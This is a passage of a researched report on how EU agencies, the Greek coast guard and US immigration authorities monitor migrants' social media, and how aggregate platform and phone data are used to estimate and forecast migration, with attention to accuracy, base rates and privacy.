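Frontex had already bought such a service. Frontex's *Service contract for the provision of social media analysis and monitoring* (2015) specifies 12 monthly reports over 14 months, to help the agency anticipate irregular migration and plan joint operations. The agency preferred bidders who had done similar work for law enforcement. Frontex's *Service contract for the provision of social media analysis and monitoring* (2016) records that seven companies bid and that the German firm Exop won with a price of €298,000. The notices do not show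 what the reports contained or whether they were any good.

Frontex kept looking for more automated monitoring. In its *Invitation to industry forecasting changes in the migration flows using open sources* (2018), Frontex invited companies to a one-day workshop in Warsaw on tools that could track social media sentiment and people's intentions to travel onward. EASO had heard similar pitches and was less impressed. One of its analysts noted that "most oversell a bit", and the agency told the Bureau it had decided not to get involved.

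### The Greek coast guard's software

The Hellenic Coast Guard, which patrols Greece's sea borders, later bought software with some of the same functions. In February 2022 the researcher Phoebus Simeonidis found its tender for an upgrade to its computer room. The €726,000 project, partly funded by the EU, included a tool for monitoring social media. According to Chelioudakis, the specification required bots that would map people's friends, comments and likes while imitating human users so that platforms wouldn't block them. On Telegram, the tool was to record the members and full contents of group conversations with up to 10,000 people.

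The coast guard's software is far more intrusive than anything EASO described, because it would keep what each person wrote, with a name attached, whereas EASO's analysts looked at posts and wrote summaries. Two Greek companies won the contract in September 2022 and delivered the tools in March 2023. Chelioudakis runs Homo Digitalis, one of the groups that complained to the Greek data protection authority about the purchase. He reported in July 2026 that the authority's investigation, opened in February 2022, was still unfinished. He doesn't claim to know whether the coast guard has used the software. The EDPS can't intervene because it supervises EU bodies, not national ones.

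### What the EU agencies may do now

Frontex now has a stronger legal basis for monitoring social media than it had when it published the 2019 tender. The new border rules include open-source intelligence and analysis of internet activity, including social media, among the services of EUROSUR, the network through which Frontex and national border authorities share surveillance information. Frontex must still follow Regulation 2018/1725 when it handles personal data. The rules alone are not evidence that Frontex runs a programme like the one it cancelled.

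Europol has an even clearer power, because its founding regulation lets it collect information, including personal data, from public sources such as the internet for its work against serious crime, which includes migrant smuggling. A Europol analyst who reads a smuggler's advertisement may also read the questions refugees have posted under it. It is much less clear how often that happens and what Europol does with the questions.

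*Regulation (EU) 2021/2303* (European Parliament and Council, 2021) replaced EASO's founding law when the office became EUAA. It contains an article on information analysis, the subject of the draft provision that Wiewiórowski wanted to amend. EUAA's declared use of social media is modest. In a record on the platforms it uses, EUAA (2024) says it publicises its work, informs people who may need protection, and counts views, likes and shares to see how its own posts perform.

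EUAA also helps national officials do their own searches. In a separate record, EUAA (2024) described a forum where experts from member states exchange open-source intelligence methods for asylum cases and explore sharing tools. The agency stressed that the forum was not a search tool. EUAA's register of data processing still listed the forum in 2026. The record covers the experts' names and email addresses, not the asylum seekers they investigate, so it gives little information about which methods they have shared.

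### Checking asylum seekers' own profiles

Officers who decide asylum claims look at social media for a different reason: many applicants arrive without reliable papers, and a Facebook page may help to show who they are, where they have lived and whether their account is true. In 2016 Norway's immigration directorate asked other European countries whether they checked applicants' profiles. EMN's *AHQ on use of social media (OSINT) in processing claims* (2016), compiled by the EU's network for sharing information on migration, has answers from 21 countries. Six had a system for checking profiles, and nine more checked occasionally. Luxembourg checked daily, and its officers used interviews to confront applicants with what they had found. The UK replied that it did not check.

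The best study of how these checks work is *Seeking asylum in the digital era* (Bolhuis and van Wijk, 2020), for which two criminologists in Amsterdam interviewed 43 officials, mostly in five countries, between November 2017 and May 2018. Practice may have changed since then.

| Country | Whose profiles officers checked | How they went about it |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Every applicant's, from March 2016 | Standalone computers and special accounts, with a specialist team for difficult cases |
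| Belgium | Applicants whose information raised doubts | A specialist unit trained caseworkers and had staff who read Arabic and Russian |
| Norway | Mostly up to the caseworker, but more systematic from late 2016 | Younger caseworkers checked more often than older ones |
| Sweden | Up to the caseworker | A specialist team helped with security and war-crimes cases |
| Germany | Nobody's | The asylum office searched some applicants' phones instead |

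The Dutch used special computers because searching for an applicant's name online from a government office can leave a trace. The government the applicant fled may then learn where they have sought asylum. In Norway, one police official thought that only trained staff should do these searches.

Officers used social media profiles to check applicants' basic claims. One Syrian told the Dutch authorities that he had lived in Damascus all his life, but they found photographs of him in Aleppo, in military dress and holding a Kalashnikov. The photographs gave officers good reason to question him further, though they did not prove a crime. Other inferences were much weaker. Norwegian caseworkers argued over their colleagues' conclusion that a man was Syrian because he had a Syrian flag as his profile picture and many Syrian friends. Norway also turned down applicants who said they were under 18,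 on the grounds that their Facebook pages gave their age as 21, although children often enter a false age to open an account.

Officials pointed out that a profile can also support a claim when it matches the rest of the applicant's story. Dutch officers in particular found the checks useful. Their immigration service calculated that over 60% of the concerns it passed to the intelligence services between October 2016 and April 2017 came from its screening procedure, in which social media played an important part. The figure doesn't measure how many of those concerns were well founded. None of the officials interviewed knew of a formal evaluation, and none of the countries in Norway's survey had reported one.

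Phone checks in Germany suggest that the data may rarely contradict asylum seekers' stories. In the nine months from September 2017, the country's asylum office examined about 5,000 phones and other devices belonging to people without identity papers. The data supported the applicant's story in about a third of cases, contradicted it in only around 100, and were no help in nearly all the others.

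Dutch courts have had to decide how much social media posts can prove in cases under Article 1F of the Refugee Convention, which denies refugee status to people when there are serious reasons to believe they have committed war crimes or other grave offences. One Syrian had appeared in a YouTube video reading a rebel group's statement, after which fighters fired an improvised heavy weapon called a hell cannon. He had also told journalists and immigration officers that he had been a commander. The court upheld his exclusion from refugee status, treating the footage as support for the other evidence.

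In another case, the immigration service relied partly on a man's "like" of a photograph of Syrian air force intelligence officers, and on posts by strangers accusing him of helping to suppress protests. The court rejected this. The like didn't show that he had taken part in any crime, and the accusations weren't objective evidence because anyone can post them. The different rulings are sensible, because the first man's own words and actions connected him to the weapon, while the second man's file consisted largely of associations and hearsay.

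Belgian law allows the asylum office to ask applicants for relevant social media material if it suspects that they are withholding information, and a refusal can count against them alongside other evidence. Bolhuis and van Wijk also cite a report that Danish officials sometimes asked applicants for their Facebook passwords and told those who refused that the law required them to cooperate.

Some applicants bring their own posts to the hearing to show that their criticism of a government would put them in danger at home. IARMJ's *Social Media Guidelines and Explanatory Note* (2025), from an international association of refugee and migration judges, suggests that judges ask how easily the applicant could have altered the account and whether a few selected posts fairly represent it. Judges should also consider who could see the posts and whether the home government watches its citizens abroad.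 They should also ask whether the applicant could delete the account before returning, and how being made to do so would affect their fundamental rights.

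## Can social-media data measure or forecast migration without tracking individuals?

A town about to receive refugees needs to know how many are coming and when, but it has little need for their names. Official figures rarely arrive in time. Chi, Abel and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring Global Migration Flows using Online Data* that only 45 governments provide data on migration, and that figures for a group of wealthy countries appear three years late. Researchers have tried to fill the gap with social-media data. EASO's analysts read individual posts to describe whole groups, whereas these researchers mostly work with totals. Someone, often the platform or a phone company, still has to process individual records to produce those totals.

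### Counts from the advertising system

Facebook lets advertisers choose an audience, such as women in Madrid who used to live in Venezuela, and estimates how many people an advert could reach. Researchers can request the same number without seeing any profiles. *Data Innovation in Demography, Migration and Human Mobility* (Bosco, Grubanov-Boskovic and colleagues, 2022), a review by the European Commission's research service, describes a study that used such counts to estimate migrant populations in 119 countries. The study detected the increase in the number of Venezuelans living in Colombia and Spain in 2018.

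The count covers only people who use Facebook, so the researcher has to scale it up:

migrants ≈ users counted ÷ share of that group using the platform

Suppose Facebook reports 30,000 users in a country who used to live in Peru, and 60% of the Peruvians there use Facebook. The estimate is 30,000 ÷ 0.6, or 50,000 people. An error in the 60% figure can change the estimate substantially.

| Share the researcher assumes | Estimated Peruvians |
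|---|---|
| 40% | 75,000 |
| 50% | 60,000 |
| 60% (the true share) | 50,000 |
| 75% | 40,000 |

A ministry that used the first row to plan school places would plan for 25,000 people who aren't there. A change in the share of Peruvians who use Facebook can also look like migration. If more older people join and the true share rises from 60% to 66%, Facebook will count 33,000 users. Dividing by the old 60% gives 55,000, so the country seems to have gained 5,000 Peruvians although nobody has moved.

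Researchers now trust these counts less than they once did. *Unified framework for measuring segregation resolves how social and geographical space jointly* (2026), a study of American neighbourhoods rather than migration, treats Meta's audience figures as noisy measurements and combines them with surveys and census data to estimate who uses Facebook. Migration researchers could do the same where good surveys exist, but few surveys reach recent arrivals.

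### Ukrainians in the EU

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the UN refugee agency could count people crossing into neighbouring countries but could not track where they went next, because the Schengen area has few internal border checks. In *The potential of Facebook advertising data for understanding flows of people*, Minora, Bosco and colleagues (2022) estimated where they went using weekly user counts from Facebook's advertising system. The system did not give nationality, so they counted users who had listed Ukrainian as a language.

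They then multiplied the official pre-war number of Ukrainians in each country by the percentage growth in those users. This works without knowing what share of Ukrainians use Facebook, as long as newcomers are as likely to use it as the Ukrainians who were already there. By the fifth week of the war, Poland accounted for 33% of the increase across the EU, Germany for 17% and Czechia for 15%. More than half of the people leaving Ukraine had entered Poland first, so many had apparently travelled on.

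The pre-war counts correlated strongly with official statistics on Ukrainian residents, at 0.93, where 1 would mean that the two sets of figures rose and fell together perfectly. This doesn't show that the estimates were the right size, because doubling every one of them would leave the correlation unchanged. The comparison also covered settled residents rather than refugees. For refugees, the researchers could only compare trends with recorded arrivals in Poland and Hungary. The trends were similar except in Hungary's first week, when the Facebook estimates lagged behind.

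The count included anyone active in the previous 30 days, so a woman who opened Facebook in Kraków and then in Berlin a week later was counted in both countries. The study also left out Russian speakers because it could not distinguish those fleeing Ukraine from others abroad. At the 2001 census, almost 30% of Ukraine's population had Russian as their mother tongue.

### Tweets and phones at the Turkish border

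Location-tagged posts show movement more directly. Someone who tweets from Caracas in May and from Bogotá in July has probably travelled. *Migrant mobility flows characterized with digital data* (Mazzoli, Diechtiareff and colleagues, 2019) used such tweets to study the exodus from Venezuela and found results consistent with official statistics at country level. The paper suggests that the method can also reveal preferred routes and the areas where people settle. But to detect a journey, a program has to connect one person's posts from different places, even if the published map shows only flows.

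The main weakness of Twitter data is that only about 1% to 3% of tweets carry a usable location. HumMingBird, an EU-funded project to improve migration statistics, ran into this problem when it studied the Turkish border. In late February 2020, Turkey announced it would no longer stop refugees from leaving for Europe. Politicians and media claimed that more than 100,000 had left through the border town of Edirne, while UN agencies estimated that about 13,000 had gathered at the crossings. *Combining Twitter and Mobile Phone Data to Observe Border-Rush* (Arcila Calderón, Aydoğdu and colleagues, 2024) checked these claims against tweets and records from the Turkish phone company Turkcell.

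The study found 10,684 tweets from the border area, by 1,460 users. Only 97 had written in the languages of countries whose citizens need a visa for the EU, and many people tweeted in several languages, so language was a poor guide to origin.

The phone records covered far more people. Turkcell selected about 38,000 foreign subscribers who had been in the two border provinces around that time. At the peak, about 17,000 subscribers from countries whose citizens need a visa, such as Syria and Afghanistan, were near the border, compared with 6,000 on 1 January. Many of their phones later disappeared from the network, and the researchers used this to estimate that between 10,000 and 20,000 of these subscribers had crossed in March.

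About half of the main migrant groups used Turkcell, so dividing by that share would give 20,000 to 40,000 people. But a phone also disappears from the records when its owner changes operator or stops using it. The same method gave an estimate of 2,000 to 4,000 crossings by subscribers who needed no visa. Their number at the border had not risen since January, and most of them probably lived there. The estimate for migrants therefore probably includes some ordinary trips home and abandoned SIM cards, and the figure of 100,000 looks much too high.

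Twitter was more useful for learning what people were talking about. Migrants asked about meeting points, roads and changes in border surveillance. The researchers read these tweets without names attached, but a border officer would also find them useful.

### Following accounts out of Idomeni

One earlier study openly followed individuals. In February 2016, two researchers collected 5,000 public Instagram posts from Idomeni, a refugee camp on Greece's northern border, and reviewed about 3,000 profiles by hand. To find out where the account holders would be a year and a half later, they asked permission to follow their accounts. According to Bosco and colleagues, 28% agreed.

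Few of these people were definitely refugees. The researchers identified 1% of the accounts they could follow as belonging to migrants and thought another 30% probably did. Many of the other profiles belonged to volunteers, aid organisations and reporters.

By late 2017, some of the migrants had reached several EU countries. Their distribution correlated with recorded migration between 2010 and 2016 at about 0.75, which is quite good for such a small group. But people who let a stranger follow their account may differ from those who refuse, and someone hiding from the authorities would be unlikely to agree.

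Instagram heavily restricted researchers' access to its data in April 2016, two months after the posts from Idomeni. *The Ethics of Social Media Analytics in Migration Studies* (Mahoney, Le Louvier and Lawson, 2023) describes how Facebook and Instagram later closed more of the channels outsiders had used to collect public posts, sometimes with little or no warning. The restrictions protected users from careless outsiders, but they also gave the companies a large advantage in this research.

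### The view from inside Meta

Chi and colleagues used the records of three billion Facebook users to estimate monthly migration between 181 countries from 2019 to 2022. Four of the five researchers work at Meta, which predicts each user's home country from signals such as internet addresses, activity and the location given on the profile. A program then identifies users who lived mainly in one country for a year and mainly in another the following year, and adds up the moves. The team estimated that 39.1 million people migrated in 2022.

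Dividing the number of Facebook users who migrate by the share of the population on Facebook can overstate migration from poor countries, because people there who can afford a phone and internet access are also more likely to be able to afford to emigrate. In a hypothetical country of ten million where 20% of people use Facebook, 20,000 users might leave in a year but only 10,000 of the eight million other inhabitants, for a true total of 30,000. Dividing 20,000 by 0.2 gives 100,000, more than three times the true total. In the team's own data, this method overstated migration from poorer countries several times over.

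To correct for this, it divided by a mixture of two numbers:

income × share using Facebook + (1 − income) × r

"Income" is the country's income per person as a fraction of the richest country's, and *r* is a constant the team chose to make its results fit New Zealand's official migration figures. In 2019 *r* was 0.46. If the imaginary country's income is 0.05, the divisor is 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.46, or about 0.45, and the estimate falls to roughly 45,000, which is still too high but much closer to 30,000.

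In tests against Swedish records, the correction reduced the error by about 53% compared with the simple method. The corrected estimates correlated at 0.98 with New Zealand's figures and 0.94 with those of 22 European countries. The European result is the better test, since the team had already used New Zealand's figures to choose *r*. The method errs where migration doesn't follow the usual pattern. For example, it underestimates moves from Samoa to New Zealand. New Zealand admits many Samoans by lottery, so these emigrants are less likely to be well off. Outsiders can't fully check the work, because Meta doesn't publish the share of each country's population that uses Facebook.

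These estimates are of little use in an emergency because the program takes a year to establish whether someone has stayed, and it leaves out people passing through. A six-month version also gave reasonable results, but staff at a reception centre may need figures within days.

### From counting to forecasting

To forecast migration, researchers need a sign that appears before people move. Web searches may provide one, since someone who hopes to settle in Gaziantep may look it up first. Bocconi University's *Predicting Refugee Movements* summarises a study by Ebru Şanlıtürk and Francesco Billari, who found that searches for the names of Turkish provinces correlated with the number of Syrian refugees in those provinces. The signal is imperfect because people also search for a province when a relative lives there or when it has been in the news.

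Other forecasters combine several signals. Minora and colleagues cite a model that used Google searches and a database of news events to predict asylum applications in European countries four weeks ahead. Such a model relies on signals that preceded past rises in applications, so it is likely to predict poorly when something new happens, such as Turkey's overnight decision to open its border.

The EU put about €5 million into ITFLOWS, a project that ran from 2020 to 2023 and produced a forecasting program called EUMigraTool. According to the EU's research portal, CORDIS, the project's purpose was to provide accurate predictions for the reception, relocation and integration of migrants.

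The part that forecasts asylum applications uses news headlines from around the world, not migrants' posts. It translates the headlines into English, calculates the share of coverage on each topic, and combines this with past asylum figures to give a range for the next month. Blasi Casagran and Stavropoulos (2024), in *Developing AI predictive migration tools to enhance humanitarian support*, give the example of a forecast that 100 to 150 people from Mali will arrive in Italy, 60% of them women, which aid groups could use to prepare suitable accommodation and supplies.

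The tool's builders tested it on seven countries of origin and eight destinations. If it predicted 120 applicants and 100 came, they recorded an error of 20%. For each pair of countries, they reported the median, or middle, error across the months. They say the tool has reached up to 80% accuracy and does well on very busy routes. But the median doesn't show how large the errors were in the worst months, which may be those when a sudden rise in arrivals leaves people without beds. Among the 17 NGOs that helped design and test the tool, some said a month's notice would be enough to arrange interpreters or legal advice. Others needed longer, and one suggested three months.

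ITFLOWS also analysed tweets, mainly to learn how people in Europe felt about immigration. In Mitrou, Fee and Poblet (2022), *GEN-Requirement No.6*, its independent ethics board asked how the developers dealt with bots, how accurate the locations were and what had been done about bias. When the developers pointed to a warning on the website, the board replied that "a disclaimer cannot be considered an explanation". It added that a wrong forecast could do significant harm even if the person who believed it meant well.

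### Shelter or barbed wire

Other advisers to ITFLOWS, an EU research project, worried more about what governments would do with a correct forecast. Disclose's *Predicting migration flows with artificial intelligence* (2022) quoted internal ethics reports that warned of governments using the data to "create ghettos of migrants", and of hate speech in places that expected new arrivals. Alexander Kjærum of the Danish Refugee Council, who sat on the project's users board, feared that states would use the information to "throw up more barbed wire". Frontex had supplied data and named ITFLOWS among the EU research projects with the most operational potential. The project replied that the reports were only drafts. Its coordinator, Cristina Blasi Casagran, insisted that nobody would misuse the software and said it would help allocate resources to people arriving.

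AlgorithmWatch's *ITFLOWS using machine learning and sentiment analysis* records the developers' promise never to make the tool available to governments for managing migration. Yet in 2022 the intended users included municipalities, which are public authorities. In Access Now's *Open letter to the ITFlows Consortium*, civil society groups and academics acknowledged the tool's humanitarian aim but called for its withdrawal. They argued that safeguards could not stop border authorities from exploiting it, and that a lack of forecasts was not the cause of Europe's harsh treatment of migrants.

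By late 2024, Blasi Casagran and Stavropoulos had described a tool open only to humanitarian organisations. Policymakers could read six-monthly public reports on the main trends. The project had put the tool on hold after the Danish Refugee Council decided it could not host the tool. The project also ruled out merging it with other forecasting tools because governments own most of them.

The project took the danger seriously, but restricting access gives limited protection. The forecasts rely on public news and statistics, and the developers published their methods, so a border agency with good programmers could build something similar. Whether the critics' fears are justified also depends on how detailed a forecast is. A forecast that 150 Malians may apply for asylum in Italy next month wouldn't help a patrol decide where to watch, but a daily map of phones near a river might.

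### How far totals protect people

Combining people's data into totals protects individuals best when the groups are large. Meta also adds small random changes to its migration totals, a technique called differential privacy, so that nobody can use them to work out whether a particular person moved. These changes alter the monthly figure by fewer than seven people in 95% of cases. That hides one family's journey, but a flow of 5,000 people remains visible, and a government can still respond by closing the route.

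Removing names is a less reliable way to protect privacy. Mahoney and colleagues describe a project that released the supposedly anonymous Facebook data of about 1,700 students. Outsiders soon identified the university from details such as its courses and approximate location, which put the students' privacy at risk. A similar failure in a study of migrants could expose their immigration status or put relatives at home under pressure. Mahoney and colleagues also warn that police who use social-media profiling to detect arrivals may push people onto more dangerous routes.

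The HumMingBird researchers took several precautions against this. Turkcell kept the raw phone records on its own servers and gave the researchers only totals. They grouped nationalities so that readers could not single out Syrians or Afghans, and they never matched phone records with Twitter accounts. They also waited a long time before publishing, in case the results revealed where people were crossing illegally. The delay made the findings safer for people at the border in 2020, but it meant that no aid group could use them to decide where to put up tents that March. Arcila Calderón and colleagues warn that governments could give themselves the legal power to process such sensitive data for their own purposes, including tighter border controls, and a government with that power would have no reason to delay using the results.

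## How accurate is the monitoring, and on whom do its errors fall?

Mistakes in monitoring individuals fall on particular people, who may lose a visa over a post they didn't write or an officer didn't understand, whereas a wrong migration forecast may leave a town short of beds. The US government has published little about how often monitoring leads to such mistakes. Most of the official evidence comes from pilot programs that began in 2015 and 2016 and from intelligence emails written in 2021, and officials have blacked out much of it.

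### Looking for rare people

Suppose a million people apply for visas and 100 of them are real threats. A tool catches 90% of the threats and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. These figures are invented and probably generous to the tool. It would correctly flag 90 people and wrongly flag 9,999, so fewer than 1% of its 10,089 flags would be correct.

A vendor could truthfully advertise this tool as 99% accurate because it sorts 99% of applicants correctly. A program that never flagged anyone would be 99.99% accurate but useless. When threats are this rare, an agency needs to know both the share of real threats the tool catches and the share of harmless people it flags.

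Improving the tool helps, though less than one might expect.

| Hypothetical case | Threats flagged | Threats missed | Harmless people flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool | 90 | 10 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| A tenth as many false flags | 90 | 10 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| A tenth as many errors of both kinds | 99 | 1 | 1,000 | 9.0% |
| Original tool, but only 10 threats in the million | 9 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.09% |

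Even with a tenth as many false flags, the tool is wrong about 11 people for every threat it finds.

Real attackers may be much rarer than 100 in a million. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calculated that from 2002 to 2016 one deadly terrorist got through for every 379 million decisions to let a foreigner enter, according to an article in Government Executive. At 15 million visa applications a year, that would be about one every 25 years. The figure leaves out attackers whom officers turned away and plotters who killed nobody, so it understates how many dangerous people apply. But the true rate would have to be thousands of times higher to match the example's 100 in a million.

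A much larger share of flags are correct when officers are looking for something common. If 2% of applicants had lied about a job or a marriage, a tool with the same error rates would flag 18,000 of them and 9,800 honest people, so about 65% of its flags would be correct. Governments screen for fraud as well as terrorism, and the rare-event problem is a much weaker objection to screening for fraud.

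An agency can also use the tool only to choose which files an officer reads. At half an hour each, the 10,089 flagged files would take about 5,000 hours to read, compared with 500,000 hours for all one million. The flagged group contains threats at 89 times the rate of applicants in general, so this is a sensible use of officers' time. It is also fair to applicants if a flag leads only to a careful reading. But in practice a flag may delay a decision for months, and CBP keeps the information it links to a traveller for 75 years.

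### What the pilots found

After the December 2015 terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California, 25 senators asked DHS to check applicants' social media for links to terrorism. DHS set up a task force and started the pilots. The department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, examined them between July and October 2016.

According to DHS OIG's *DHS' Pilots for Social Media Screening Need Increased Rigor to Ensure Scalability* (2017), inspectors had planned to review DHS's policies and procedures more broadly but narrowed their work when they discovered that DHS was not measuring how well the pilots performed. They also couldn't assess written procedures for the pilots, because there were none.

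In the first pilot the inspectors describe, USCIS used a search tool to look for refugee applicants' social media accounts. The agency sorted applicants by whether they had a confirmed, likely or unconfirmed account, or none, and concluded that they had little presence on the platforms the tool covered. USCIS had not set the number of confirmed accounts that would count as success, so the inspectors could not tell whether the pilot had succeeded.

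In April 2016 USCIS began a second pilot, in which it asked refugees to volunteer their usernames. It tested a tool from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, alongside manual searches. The tool sometimes returned accounts that didn't belong to the applicants, so officers had to check the results by hand. USCIS decided that the tool wasn't viable and that people were better at finding the right accounts. That August, ICE started its own pilot with visa applicants. ICE had chosen some things to measure but had no plan for using the measurements to judge whether the programme worked.

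The inspectors found that DHS was preparing to extend social media screening across the department without knowing whether it worked. DHS accepted the criticism and promised benchmarks, but said that when the task force began, neither the government nor the private sector had the means to screen social media on a large scale. The inspectors considered the promise only a partial answer and kept their recommendation open. They praised an outside assessment of screening tools, which had reached them too late for the review, for including many useful measures, so DHS may know more about the accuracy of its tools than it has made public.

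In a briefing for the incoming administration at the end of 2016, quoted by the Brennan Center, USCIS reported on its social media checks of about 12,000 refugee applicants and 1,500 people seeking other immigration benefits. USCIS said the checks had helped in "a small number of cases", mainly by suggesting further questions to ask. It had not denied any of the 1,500 benefit cases solely or primarily because of what it found online.

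The most damaging result came from three of the four programmes for refugees, where officers found no clear link to a security concern in applicants' accounts, even when other checks had marked the applicant as a potential threat. This suggests that social media screening can miss a large share of the people it is meant to find, which would make the 90% in the example far too high. The evidence is not conclusive, because the briefing gives no number for these applicants and the other checks may have been wrong about some of them.

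Other internal records are consistent with this. The Daily Beast's *Obama Team Did Some Extreme Vetting of Muslims Before Trump* reported that several USCIS reviews of an effort dating back five years had found little actionable intelligence.

A court file contains a rare set of figures on what the checks found. It opens with a memo, *U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services Refugee Social Media Vetting Expansion* (Taylor and Rodriguez, 2016), in which DHS's intelligence chief and the director of USCIS told the Secretary of Homeland Security that expanding the checks was an "immediate operational imperative". The next pages include an undated tally from an unidentified pilot. Reviewers found "derogatory" information 17 times, found none 2,474 times and answered "maybe" eight times. Derogatory findings were therefore 0.7% of the total, or 1% with the doubtful cases. USCIS used "derogatory"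 broadly enough to include a username that refers to violence, so the tally doesn't show that 17 people were dangerous.

Better figures probably exist. USCIS (2020) released 148 pages about its pilots and policies in response to a request from the American Civil Liberties Union, but 140 of them had redactions. In one review, the agency compared three ways of checking people who had entered on fiancé visas and were applying for permanent residence. The three methods were searching by hand, using a commercial program whose scores picked out cases for manual review, and using another program that filtered posts by place and keyword. The comparison could show whether the software was worth having, but USCIS blacked out the results.

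All these pilots are about ten years old, and some of their problems have eased. Software translates Arabic far better now, and when applicants list their accounts on a form, officers can skip the search that the DARPA tool failed at. Neither improvement helps if the account contains nothing relevant, or if someone planning an attack leaves it off the form. *The U.S. Should Tread Carefully on Social Media Vetting*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, warned that a terrorist could give officials a false or incomplete list while honest applicants supplied accounts that took time to read.

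### What account names add

The White House budget office based its 2021 decision on the same lack of evidence. DHS wanted to collect social media identifiers from an estimated 30 million applicants a year, according to the Knight Institute's *A Promising First Step Towards Curtailing Social Media Surveillance*. Under federal rules, an agency that collects information from the public must show that the information has "practical utility". The definition, which the Brennan Center quotes, requires "actual, not merely the theoretical or potential, usefulness" and takes account of accuracy, reliability and whether the agency can process the information in time.

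OMB told DHS in its *Notice of Office of Management and Budget Action* (2021) that it had not adequately shown that social media identifiers are useful. OMB's other reason was that the new president had rescinded the executive order behind the request, so the decision partly reflected a change of government. The decision did not prove that the identifiers are useless, and DHS remained free to try again with better evidence.

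On his first day in office, President Biden ordered a review of how the government used social media identifiers in deciding visas. The National Counterterrorism Center, which checks applicants against intelligence records, contributed an assessment that the identifiers had "very little impact on improving the screening accuracy of relevant systems", according to emails described in the Knight Institute's *State Department Rule Requiring Visa Applicants to Register Their Social Media Handles*. An intelligence official worried that the wording gave "a negative perspective" and noted that advocacy groups planned to obtain the report. Participants in the emails then discussed rewording it. Just Security's *The Government's Unexplained Reversal on Social Media Disclosure Requirements* quotes another email, in which an intelligence official acknowledged that identifiers "add no value" to visa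 screening.

A lawyer at the Knight Institute concluded that the policy was "totally ineffective", which is a somewhat stronger claim than the documents make. The center examined its own screening figures for certain groups, whose names the government redacted from the document that the Institute catalogues as Knight Institute's *Current Use of [redacted] in Screening and Vetting*. A consular officer reading an applicant's page might notice a false job or an undisclosed marriage that no intelligence system would find. But the center had better access to information about secret successes than any outside critic, and its assessment is the strongest official evidence on the question.

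USCIS seems to have contributed less to the review. A March 2021 email thread (Knight Institute's *Email thread between Casie Antalis, Randall Kaplan, Todd Seidl, and [redacted]* (2021)) concerns the agency's refusal to answer two parts of the president's request. One was subsection D, which covers social media identifiers, according to the Institute's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2022). The government finished the review in October 2021 but did not release it, so outsiders cannot check whether the final version kept the center's finding.

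No later public evaluation explains why the policy changed. In February 2026 the budget office approved a USCIS request nearly identical to the one it had rejected, without giving a public reason. The Knight Institute (2026) sued in August for records that might show what evidence the office had considered.

The Knight Institute's *ICE Memo Results from CTCEU Re Vetting Initiative* (2018) describes a memo in which ICE listed "success stories" from its counterterrorism unit. The Institute noted that only one appeared to concern a visa applicant. The others seem to have involved people who already held visas, so the memo offers more support for checking people after they arrive than for screening applications.

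Success stories such as the Dutch officers' discovery of the Kalashnikov photographs show that a search can turn up something useful. Judging a programme also requires knowing how many people officers searched, how many they wrongly suspected, and whether an ordinary interview would have found the same thing. Governments may have better cases that they keep secret to avoid teaching people what to delete. They could still publish the numbers of people searched and wrongly suspected without revealing how any one search worked.

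### How officers and software misread posts

USCIS understood the main problems. In draft guidance from 2017, in the same court file as the tally, it warned officers that they might not be able to tell who was responsible for a post or what the person meant. It listed dialect, religious connotations, slang, sarcasm and symbolism among the causes.

The most basic mistake is attaching the wrong account to an applicant. According to the guidance, this can happen when people have similar personal details or share an email account or phone. Even if the applicant credibly explains that someone else wrote the posts, the officer is supposed to ask about their relationship. That makes sense when two brothers share a phone and one of them supports an armed group, but it works badly when software has matched the applicant with a stranger, because there is no relationship to describe.

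Readers can mistake jokes for threats when they don't recognise the reference. The British traveller who tweeted that he was going to "destroy America" had also tweeted that he would dig up Marilyn Monroe's grave, a joke from a television show. The Brennan Center's 2025 comments describe a Texas schoolboy, aged about 12, who reportedly said that his main goal was to "blow up". He was quoting a TikTok meme in which the phrase means becoming a successful musician, but his teacher took it for a threat and police arrested him. The teacher knew the boy and spoke his language, but an immigration officer reading a stranger's posts will often have neither advantage.

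Quotations can also be misread. According to the Brennan Center, FBI agents and courts have mistaken rap lyrics in tweets for threats. Software that looks only for words can make cruder errors. In 2025 the US Defense Department, searching its files for material about diversity, flagged posts about the *Enola Gay*, the aircraft that dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, because its name contains the word "gay".

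A bad translation is more dangerous, because it can add a threat that isn't in the original and still read as clear English. In 2023 Instagram's automatic translation added the words "Palestinian terrorist" to some users' profiles that contained a Palestinian flag and an Arabic phrase of prayer and gratitude. An officer who read only the English would have seen users apparently calling themselves terrorists.

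Other people's behaviour can also count against an applicant. The 2017 guidance lists support for illegal activity by close family or friends as an example of derogatory information. That is reasonable if the applicant sent money to help with a crime, but ICE has relied on much weaker connections. The Brennan Center's *Social Media Surveillance by Homeland Security Investigations* (2019) describes memos in which ICE told immigration courts that young migrants belonged to gangs, often citing their online contacts or their clothes in photographs. Such a memo could keep a person in detention. Yet a teenager whose school has gang members will probably have some of them as Facebook friends, whether or not he is involved with the gang.

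Misreading can also hide real threats. An officer who has read hundreds of violent jokes may dismiss the one serious post, and the public rarely learns of such cases.

### Why a good test score may not carry over

Suppose a company tests the tool from the visa example on 1,000 posts, half of them threats and half harmless. The tool still catches 90% of the threats and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless posts, giving 450 correct flags and five wrong ones. The company can report that 99% of the tool's flags are correct. But when an agency uses the same tool on a million applicants, 100 of them threats, fewer than 1% of its flags are correct, because it wrongly flags 1% of almost a million harmless people.

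Test material also tends to be tidier than real accounts. An immigration officer may have to interpret a blurred photograph from 2014 or a sentence that mixes Arabic, French and private jokes. In many tests, a correct answer is one that matches the label people gave the post, so a tool could match every label and still be bad at predicting violence.

Current language models interpret slang and sarcasm far better than the tools of 2016 did, so repeating the old pilots would probably produce fewer misinterpretations. The Brennan Center argues that even current language tools make frequent and obvious errors, and cites one that labelled parts of the US Constitution as AI-generated. The example is weak evidence because it comes from 2023 and detecting AI-written text is a different task from translating a post or judging whether it is a threat.

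Interpreting posts more accurately still doesn't establish what a person intends to do. A language model may correctly identify "martyr" in a funeral caption as an expression of grief, which would save many people from suspicion, but it can't find a plan that nobody posted.

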